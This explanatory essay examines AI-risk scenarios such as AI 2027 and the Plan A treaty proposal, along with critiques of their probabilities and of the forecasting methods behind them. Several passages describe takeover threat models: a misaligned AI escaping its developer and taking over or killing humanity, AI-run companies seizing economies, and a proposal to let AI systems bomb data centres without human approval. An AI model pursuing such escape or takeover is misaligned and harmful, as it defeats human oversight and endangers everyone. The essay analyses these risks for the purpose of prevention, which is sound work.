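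The remaining 1.5 percent helps explain why the pause ends. The writers assume that China (or the United States) hides as many chips as it can and uses them to build a dangerous military AI, which they estimate would take somewhat more than a decade. Treaties also tend to break down. Alexander points to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the New START arms treaty, which expired in 2026. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms keep shrinking the data centre needed to train a dangerous system. A fifty-year pause would give all three problems time to wreck the agreement. In effect, the writers searched their own plan for ways it could fail and chose the length of the pause accordingly.

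Since the plan is a recommendation and only its effects are a prediction, the scenario needed a rule for how each country behaves. Alexander says America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country follows its own incentives and tries to thwart America when it benefits from doing so. In the story, China accepts the plan because it also fears losing control of AI and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

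The AI Futures Project compares its plan with four others. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises them:

- Plan B is to fight China by sabotaging its AI projects, which buys time.
- Plan C is to burn the lead. An American company that is ahead spends its advantage on safety, roughly as in AI 2027.
- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
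- Plan S is to shut everything down.

Every plan except Plan D removes a different requirement from the failure path of AI 2027. In that path, OpenBrain keeps going because a competitor is close behind. Plan A tries to bind both sides, and Plan B tries to set the competitor back. Plan C leaves the competitor where it is and relies on a lead that may be only a few months. Plan S removes the technology itself.

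The writers sympathise with Plan S but think it would be hard to persuade people to accept a total halt, and that the halt would be likely to collapse. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who use AI systems to help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

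These plans are hard to compare because only one of them exists in detail. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post about further work published the day after the scenario, observes that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth. He would like to see scenarios for an indefinite halt, for limits on each country's stock of AI chips, for a single international AI project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and for a version of Plan A that begins with domestic regulation. Until somebody writes them, Plan A's detail will make it look more serious than its rivals but also attract more objections, since a paragraph about international cooperation contains nothing as specific to attack as a data centre in Mongolia.

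### Dry tinder

The scenario includes the data centre in Mongolia because of a problem that Tom Davidson raised with the writers before publication. He develops it in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Plan A is meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. It restricts software while computing power keeps growing. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

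He calculates that total computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so if the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there would have been four tenfold increases, making it 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

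These numbers are very sensitive to the factor of five. Larsen gives a best guess of six, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Over four factors of ten, the low end makes the explosion about 150 times faster and the high end about 4,100 times faster, so the year shrinks to roughly two and a half days or two hours. Applying an estimate about a single factor of ten to four of them is also a large extrapolation. But Davidson's argument doesn't need a precise figure, because even at the low end governments would have very little time to react.

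In Plan A, published algorithms accumulate along with computing power. Companies must publish new algorithms, and an international body then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore have a list of forbidden techniques. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have the means to use them, and each might be tempted to use them first for fear that another would.

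Whether this makes Plan A a bad idea depends on how dangerous the world is without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement collapses half the time, that collapse always ends in catastrophe, and that there is a 5 percent risk if the agreement holds. The total risk is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. Plan A therefore nearly halves the risk for someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 percent likely without it, but makes the risk about five times higher for someone who starts at 10 percent. Davidson makes the same point without the intermediate figures. He adds that the harm is greatest if a lack of computing power would otherwise have prevented a software explosion.

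The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them a coded message. China puts its own data centres in Canada under the same conditions. If either country cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres.

For this to work, the other country has to detect the cheating within days or even hours, and destroy the data centres before the cheat can copy the AI elsewhere or send troops to defend them. Davidson doubts both, especially if the cheat can use millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He worries most that the other country would choose not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence is stable when each side refrains from striking because the other would strike back. Under Plan A, the same reasoning would stop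 China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own in return, but the plan works only if China would destroy them anyway.

Retaliation would not help China win the race either. In the scenario's 2040, China has a little more than half as much computing power as the United States. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, where the other can't destroy them, but China has only a tenth as many of these as the United States. Mutual destruction would therefore leave China much further behind. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. Davidson recalls that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying the economy would be far greater.

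As a fix, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it seems at odds with the plan's aim of keeping people in control of AI, and a false alarm would be ruinous.

Davidson's main alternative is to freeze computing power and let software advance slowly. This has its own drawbacks. Without plenty of computing power, developers would probably need systems that reason in a form people can't read, instead of large models whose written reasoning people can follow. Software is also easier to steal than a data centre. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would begin with the freeze because it is easier to reverse. Governments can build more data centres later, but they will be very reluctant to demolish the ones they have.

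Larsen accepted this as a variant worth writing out and added that limits on computing power might be easier to enforce than the existing plan. Having a written scenario helped Davidson find the problem because it gave growth rates, locations and a sequence of events, and the next version can change one of them. Despite his objections, Davidson says he is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

### Would the two governments sign?

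Dave Friedman makes a different objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The features of a deal that would attract China are access to American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and a place near the technological frontier. Washington would be most likely to refuse these same features. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

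This exposes a weakness in stipulating that America acts wisely. The scenario gives detailed reasons why China would sign a deal, but those reasons depend on concessions from the United States, the one government whose incentives it deliberately ignores. The scenario still works as a prediction of what would follow from a deal, but as a recommendation it needs to give a reason for an American president to accept, other than the president's assumed wisdom.

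thezvi grants that it will be difficult to find terms both sides would accept, but notes that peace agreements often contain concessions that looked impossible until somebody signed them. That is true, though it would be just as true of a hopeless proposal. A more useful reply would name the event that changes Washington's mind. The scenario has something of the kind: a series of alarming AI releases in the late 2020s convinces American leaders that they have no control over the situation while the race continues. Readers can at least argue about whether such alarms would lead to a treaty or to a faster race.

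Even after signing an agreement, the two governments would need a way to settle disputes. One critic complained that the AI Futures Project had described how countries would destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle a disagreement before that point, and asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. By the standard of scenario scrutiny, the omission is serious because the governments are bound to disagree about whether some experiment is safe, and the writers need to show what happens the first time they do.

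### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped criticise and improve Plan A before its release, objected to its form, calling it an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. According to thezvi, many other readers also couldn't tell which developments the writers wanted and which they had included only for realism.

Ngo's clearest example is the ending, in which humanity hands control of the world to AI systems in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a science. This might be the best future the writers can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they thought would be easiest to persuade people to accept. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, because ordinary people could hardly understand such a change in two years, let alone consent to it. He worries that by treating anything slower as politically impossible,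 the writers help make it so. He advised them to remove all dates after the agreement, since the speed should depend on how well alignment research goes and on what voters want.

According to thezvi, the writers would also prefer a slower handover, and Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz thinks the dates had to stay because critics would have mocked a scenario without any. He may be right about the critics, but the writers could have partly adopted Ngo's suggestion by keeping the dates and attaching a condition to each, such as the test results that would justify the handover. Someone looking for intervention points needs those conditions more than the dates, because a government could then see what would have to be true before it went ahead.

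Ngo also objects to organising the plan around a race with China. He expects AI to cause serious political conflict inside both countries well before superintelligence, and thinks this would make both governments cautious. He argues that writers who treat the race as a given make it more likely, and that a treaty would last longer if it grew out of domestic regulation in each country. According to thezvi, Larsen replies that people in Washington already think in terms of a race and a plan has to acknowledge that. Larsen also included a domestic-first version in his list of scenarios that somebody should write. The disagreement affects which actor to approach first. If Ngo is right, the best intervention point may be a national law passed years before any summit.

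Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, took the complaint further, arguing that it is easy to design a scenario that quietly favours one outcome, and that mixing description, prediction and recommendation in a detailed story creates a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agreed with Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and said that Plan A would obviously never happen exactly as written. Semafor's reporter had found that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", and Kokotajlo had told the publication that the aim was careful analysis and that others might turn it into something more persuasive.

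Some readers doubted that all of Plan A's requirements would be met. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem. The product formula applies to plans as well as disasters, so a plan with five requirements, each 80 percent likely given the earlier ones, has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding completely. Greenblatt, one of the six writers, answers that Plan A still helps if governments carry it out only partly or badly, and that verification and transparency alone would help a lot.

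Which parts survive matters a lot, though. Verification alone would probably do some good. But if governments let computing power grow and published every algorithm without a credible threat to destroy data centres, they would create the situation Davidson fears.

### Paying for a measure too early

Mowshowitz thinks the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. He says people who believe this should oppose the plan, because its restrictions would be very expensive and protect against nothing. Other early measures have the same problem, but here it would affect the whole world economy.

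Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether the sceptics or those who fear AI are right. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he suggests postponing the decision by having both sides agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a "super-pandemic". If enough of them occur within some period, the sceptics become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides can accept this because the sceptics expect the triggers never to happen and those who fear AI expect that they will.

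Such triggers would turn a dated plan into a conditional one, and people would bear the largest burdens only if the world was actually moving along the failure path. But the triggers have to come early enough to leave time to act. In the five-step path, mass unemployment might not appear before the AI escapes, so a government that waited for it would miss every intervention point. A better trigger would be a model that writes most of a company's research code, which happens in step 1. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep a promise to act on such a trigger, because people have already rushed past several developments they once called obvious red lines.

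## How likely a detailed story is

The path in which a company rushes its safety testing had a probability of about one in twelve, based on made-up values for its five steps. Published scenarios are far more specific. AI 2027 describes OpenBrain running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027 at about fifty times human thinking speed. It also names the winner of the 2028 election and the type of weapon that kills everyone.

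Adding a claim to a story makes the story less probable, unless the claim is certain. If all of AI 2027 comes true, so does a version that leaves out its election result, but the shorter version can also come true under a different president.

But readers often find a story easier to believe when it has more detail. The claim "A flawed AI model will escape from the company that built it" becomes more believable once someone adds the rival's launch date, the shortened testing and the missed flaw. In his criticism of AI 2027, Marcus cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's problem about Linda the bank teller, a well-known demonstration that vivid detail can make an unlikely combination seem likely.

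The reaction is partly reasonable. Someone who couldn't think of any way for a flaw to get past the testers has now learned of one, and can sensibly raise their estimate of the chance that a flawed model will escape. They commit the conjunction fallacy only if they judge the detailed version more likely than the bare assertion.

### The exact story, its main steps and the outcome

Suppose a scenario makes ten claims, each with a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones. The probability that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Suppose only three of the claims matter to the ending: AI automates research, it has goals its developers didn't intend, and nobody stops it in time. The other seven are details like the president's name and have no effect on these three. The probability that all three come true is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

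The catastrophe could also happen without the main steps. If some other route leads to it in a fifth of the remaining cases, its total probability is 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.61. So the scenario has a probability of 0.11 as an exact story and 0.51 as a sequence of main steps, while its outcome has a probability of about 0.61. People who argue about how likely the scenario is can easily have different ones of these probabilities in mind.

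Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", but he still expected broad similarities between the story and what actually happens. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, his co-author Eli Lifland described a trade-off between detail and likelihood. The writers chose what they thought most likely on the high-level questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. Then they filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely.

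The AI's goals are one of these details. In AI 2027, the AI comes to value things that would help it achieve almost any goal, and it values them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, because it is hard to predict exactly what an AI will want. But many other goals would lead to the same ending, so the probability that the AI's goals conflict with human interests can be much higher than 20 percent.

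Counting only the main steps lets a scenario's writers excuse a failed forecast by claiming afterwards that only the parts they got right were main steps. They should therefore list the main steps when they publish the scenario. The list also has to be reasonably specific, because a description as broad as "AI causes serious trouble" covers almost anything.

### Marcus's eight longshots

Marcus called AI 2027 "a house of improbable longshots" and estimated its probability. He supposed that the story needs eight critical conditions and gave each a 5 percent chance, which he thought more than generous. "For simplicity", he treated them as statistically independent, meaning that whether one happens has no effect on the chance of the others. Multiplying the eight chances together gives about 4 in 100 billion.

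Marcus is right that the exact story is very improbable, and Kokotajlo agrees. But Marcus's number is for an unusually specific event. In AI 2027's account of 2035, the AI keeps bioengineered human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. Marcus calculated the chance that such creatures will have replaced everyone within a decade. Whether the AI keeps these creatures after humans are gone matters little to someone worried about extinction.

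The 5 percent figures are also assumptions. Marcus mentions some things the story needs, including reliable AI agents, particular political choices and humans who don't fight back, but he doesn't list eight conditions or estimate any of them separately. The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each condition. Eight independent conditions have a combined probability of 0.4 percent if each is 50 percent likely, 17 percent if each is 80 percent likely, and 43 percent if each is 90 percent likely.

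The assumption of independence makes an even bigger difference. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI research speeds up sharply in the next few years. If it does, each of the eight conditions has an 80 percent chance of happening, and otherwise each has about a 1 percent chance. Each condition's overall probability is still about 5 percent, as Marcus assumed. But the probability that all eight happen is now about 0.8 percent, more than 200 million times his figure, because the speed-up would make all of them likely.

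These numbers are invented too, and not every condition in AI 2027 depends on faster research. Dependence can also make a story less likely. Rapid AI progress might frighten governments into stopping it, in which case the early steps would make the later ones less likely. An analyst has to consider each link separately instead of assuming independence.

Marcus also conflates delayed steps with steps that never happen. He writes that if any longshot fails to arrive on time, the timeline moves back, and also that if any step doesn't happen, the whole scenario fails. If AI agents become useful for research in 2027 instead of 2025, AI 2027 is wrong about the date, but the later steps could still follow. His more modest conclusion, that the scenario almost certainly underestimates how long people have to prepare, is much better supported. He adds that he can't promise that general AI won't arrive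 within ten years.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny probability for the outcome. He warns that this can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

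*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the fallacy with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each one, and so at most about a 2 percent chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance.

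According to the entry, a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to keep the 50 percent for the last two stages, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80 percent chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with probability 0.4. His chance of passing the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as Silver's estimate. But his chance of passing all six is about 11 percent, compared with Silver's 2 percent. If he passes the first four, the chance that he is the strong candidate rises to about 87 percent, and his chance of passing the other two rises to 72 percent.

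Yudkowsky describes two further errors. People overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, even when the evidence supports them. His recommendation to give up the method entirely seems too strong, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid arithmetic. Anyone who won't do it has to guess the overall probability, and others can't see where the guess went wrong.

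A dispute over Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how hard it is to settle whether someone has committed the fallacy. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk in five stages. He gave:

- a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- a 70 percent chance that ordinary training aligns them
- a 70 percent chance that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't
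- a 60 percent chance that people catch a misaligned AI doing something alarming and shut it down
- a 20 percent chance that the AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway.

The remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent, a figure he himself considered appallingly high.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused him of all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog, who had anticipated the charge, replied that each of his figures already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people often make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. He thought Trump's case was different because passing three stages made passing a fourth very likely, whereas a misaligned AI doesn't make it close to certain that everyone dies.

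An estimate can condition on earlier failures in principle and still not adjust far enough for them. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so better methods are also less likely to work. If those methods had a 40 percent chance of working instead of 70, and the chance of a shutdown were 40 percent instead of 60, the risk would be 7.8 percent, three times his estimate. This doesn't prove that his figures are wrong. To do that, Harms has to say which figure should change and why, not just name a fallacy, and he spends most of his post trying to do this.

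Harms's point about missing routes is easier to check. None of the five stages covers the possibility that people could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated the chance of this at 8 percent, about three times his estimate for the route that the five stages describe.

Harms also shows that the method can exaggerate danger, because survival can be split into stages as easily as disaster can. Suppose 99 percent seems a reasonable guess for humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Multiplying those guesses gives only a 37 percent chance of surviving the whole century.

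The opposite error is to ignore the multiplication. A burglar with an 80 percent chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks will open all of them only about one time in nine. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people allegedly forget to multiply in such cases. In many everyday chains, success in the early stages is a sign that the later ones will go well too, so a habit of not multiplying would often do little harm. The habit fails when the stages are unrelated, as the locks are, and it fails in the same way for unrelated details in a scenario.

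### What one story leaves out

A story can be likely, as stories go, and still cover only a small part of the danger. Wei Dai made this objection to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes how people could gradually lose control to AI systems. Dai doubted that any one story could capture most of the probability, even one as broad as Christiano's, and listed five others:

- AI-powered persuasion makes everyone effectively insane.
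- Groups of people colonise the universe with their AIs' help and build "utopias" that are in fact terrible.
- AI-run companies merge until one AI controls a country's entire economy, overtakes the rest of humanity and turns on it.
- AI systems permanently adopt a mistaken version of human values, for example to make merging easier.
- An AI takes over suddenly, because a large amount of computing power was already available when somebody found the last missing piece.

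Christiano replied that the merging companies and the sudden takeover would make his own story worse without changing its outline. He classed the other three as separate problems, because he was describing only what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want. Dai thought this division was nearly backwards, and asked whether anyone should act differently depending on which category a danger belonged to.

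A measure that helps against one scenario may not help against another. Better safety tests might help against both Christiano's story and the sudden takeover, but they would do nothing about a government that uses a perfectly obedient AI for propaganda. Christiano's narrower aim was legitimate, but it means that the probability of his story, however carefully estimated, isn't the probability that AI ends in disaster.

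Lists like Dai's can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that long lists of routes to a disaster tend to raise estimates for the same reason that long lists of stages tend to lower them. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 1 percent chance. The probability of at least one is about 10 percent, but an analyst who gives each route 5 percent, because going lower feels uncomfortable, will arrive at about 40 percent.

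### Why the title said 2027

A forecast of when something will happen is usually a spread of probabilities over many years, and writers have to choose one year for their story. They can use the mode, the single most likely year, or the median, the point with half of the probability on either side. These can be years apart, as in this invented forecast for general AI:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
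|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| Later | 42% in total, no year above 20% | 100% |

The forecast's mode, or most likely year, is 2027. Its median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for general AI to arrive while giving an 80 percent chance that it arrives later. They should also consider arrival after 2030 more likely than arrival in 2027.

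Forecasts of technology often have this lopsided shape, because an invention that doesn't exist yet can't arrive in the past but can take decades. The AI Futures Project gives the more specific reason that it expects growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow over time, which slows progress and spreads the later probability over more years.

Kokotajlo, the lead writer of AI 2027, had a median of 2027 when the project started, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, that the writers kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told AXRP that the team could easily adjust the computing figures, but that moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

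Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible would be slower. In the invented forecast above, 2027 is in the same position. The description presumably suited Lifland better than Kokotajlo, who thought there was about a 50% chance of general AI by some point in 2028.

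AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives the history of both men's medians for general AI, which it defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
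| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland brought his median forward by seven years while the team was writing the scenario, then pushed it back by four years after it came out. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Several newspapers compared that old mode with the new medians, which made Kokotajlo's change of mind look larger than it was. His median had moved by two to three years.

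The writers have since moved their forecasts in the other direction, to earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

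It also changed what the forecasts mean. They now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the writers had already been assuming this, although their published material implied otherwise. If there is any real chance of a slowdown, the median for what will actually happen is later than the published one.

### A future without accidents

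Writing a scenario one period at a time introduces its own error. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary giving its author's views, not the institute's, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". The author admires AI 2027 and shares its fears, but argues that always choosing the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long a project will take by imagining that everything goes to plan.

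Lifland gave an example on AXRP of how this happens. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month of something "super crazy". A writer who chooses the most likely option every month will always leave it out. But over thirty months, roughly the time from AI 2027's publication to OpenBrain's decision whether to slow down, the chance of at least one such event is about 60 percent. The resulting story is therefore probably calmer than the future will be.

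Surprises could speed AI up or slow it down, but the delays can be much longer than the time saved. A step that should take three months can finish at most three months early, but it can finish years late. The MIRI commentary mentions a hardware breakthrough as a surprise that could speed AI up, and strict regulation, a war over Taiwan and the collapse of civilisation as surprises that could slow it down.

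Suppose a project has ten such steps in a row, and each has an 80 percent chance of taking three months, a 10 percent chance of taking one month and a 10 percent chance of taking fifteen. If every step takes three months, the project takes thirty months. The average project time is forty months, and there is a 65 percent chance that at least one step runs a year late.

AI researchers who get stuck on one method can often switch to another, so AI development isn't quite like this. Forecasters can also underestimate progress, as the 2026 updates suggest. Still, Lifland had some success in allowing for unknown problems. When AI 2027 came out, his model's median for superhuman programmers was December 2028, but he published a forecast of 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws. In the August update, he writes that 2030 now looks more accurate.

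The story itself is harder to fix. The MIRI commentary points out that adding a few strange events would make AI 2027 more realistic overall, but would make its specific story less likely, since each event is itself unlikely. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of them, even though critics would have seized on whichever ones it chose. Writers could draw surprises at random from a list, with realistic odds, and publish several versions so that no single version looks like a prediction of, say, a blockade of Taiwan in August 2027.

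Policymakers can't plan for the median alone either. If the invented forecast were correct and a government aimed to have its testing rules in force at the start of 2030, general AI would arrive before the rules in 48 percent of cases. A government ready by the start of 2027 would never be late, but in four out of five cases it would pay for at least a year of precautions before general AI existed.

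## How scenarios compare with other forecasting methods

A government that wants testing rules in force before general AI arrives needs well-founded probabilities for when that will happen. So does a reader of AI 2027 who wonders why its superhuman programmer appears in March 2027 rather than in 2035. Forecasters mainly use six methods to estimate these probabilities.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Why anyone should believe it |
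|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Similar past cases | A frequency, such as 14 percent in 25 years | The new case resembles the old ones |
| Trend extrapolation | Measurements over time | A level or a date | Whatever drove the trend will continue |
| Expert survey | Opinions of people in the field | A median and a spread | Experts know things that others don't |
| Forecasting tournament | Probabilities from competing forecasters | A combined probability | The same people did well on earlier questions |
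| Quantitative model | Data, and assumptions about causes | A range of dates with probabilities | The model also reproduces the past |
| Scenario | Starting conditions, and guesses about what each actor would do | A sequence of events | Each step seems plausible after the ones before it |

Only a scenario produces a sequence of events, which people need in order to find points where they could intervene. But its plausibility is the weakest of the reasons in the last column, because there is no record to check it against.

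### Past cases and trends

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose frequencies serve as a starting estimate. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a small group of forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He repeated the exercise in 1997 and added questions about national borders. Once the 25 years were up, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

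Three of the 21 candidates on the 1988 list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers in that time, a frequency of 14 percent. But Tetlock had picked candidates that could plausibly build a bomb. If he had counted all 200 or so countries, the frequency would have been 1.5 percent.

With advanced AI, forecasters have to choose a reference class and may also find no past cases to put in it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, points out that nobody can count how often humanity has survived the arrival of such a technology. Single steps of a failure path are easier to compare with past cases. In the five-step path, an analyst could look up how often companies have shortened safety tests after a rival announced a launch date, but there are no past cases of an AI escaping and taking over the power grid.

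Trend extrapolation needs only a series of measurements. For example, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, they would take in $100 trillion a year by around the end of 2031, on the scale of the world economy. The group gives this calculation some weight, but acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

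Forecasters can also extrapolate from measurements, such as those by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds how long a task an AI can complete at a given success rate, such as 80 percent. This length is the AI's time horizon. By December 2025, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. That month, Kokotajlo tried steady doubling in his model of when AI could replace a company's programmers. The model gave 2034, or 2030 if he assumed that the four-month pace would last.

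The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a forecaster could extend METR's trend into the early 2030s, but not to 2050. However far the trend continues, a regulator can't use it to predict what China will do when an AI can complete a month of work unaided.

### Surveys and tournaments

Expert surveys can cover almost any question, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for when all human occupations could be automated was 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. Researchers who ran a large survey of this kind, quoted by Convergence Analysis, warned that the answers "should not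 be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

A policymaker who takes the median forecast as the view of the field also misses how much experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. It reports that differences between experts account for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

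Even the organisers of a survey can misread the answers. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be slow could still answer 23 percent if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

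In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events with a deadline, and the organisers score them afterwards. Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be careful and creates a record of who forecasts well. The results for AI are mixed. Metaculus, a forecasting website, held a tournament on AI progress in 2019, and one analysis found that its forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Analysts who looked at a different set of Metaculus questions judged the forecasts more favourably, but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

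The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to combine forecasting skill with knowledge of the subject. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 people, some experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading each other. The experts began with much higher estimates of the risk that AI would cause human extinction, and the two groups had still not converged after months of debate, which the organisers called puzzling.

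One way to choose between the two groups is to compare their accuracy on questions that have since been settled. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. So their records give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't have corrected this because their errors were in the same direction.

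Experts underestimated AI progress again in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel forecast the best accuracy any AI would reach on a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from newer results that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

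Companies train their systems on problems similar to those in programming benchmarks, so an expert can be wrong about a benchmark and still be right that AI will change the economy slowly. But a government that relied on the median expert forecast to judge what AI could do would have been too relaxed, and asking more experts of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

### What a story adds and what it lacks

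These weaknesses are part of the case for scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team was motivated by a lack of good scenarios that follow events through to the end. A trend gives the time horizon in 2027 and a survey gives experts' median forecast for general AI, but forecasters still have to work out how a company, its rivals and two governments would act at that point and respond to one another.

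Writing a scenario can expose contradictions, such as a treaty that depends on monitoring technology nobody has built. It can also raise questions that no survey has included, such as whether companies that fall behind will start calling for regulation. If the scenario has dates and numbers, people can check parts of it against events.

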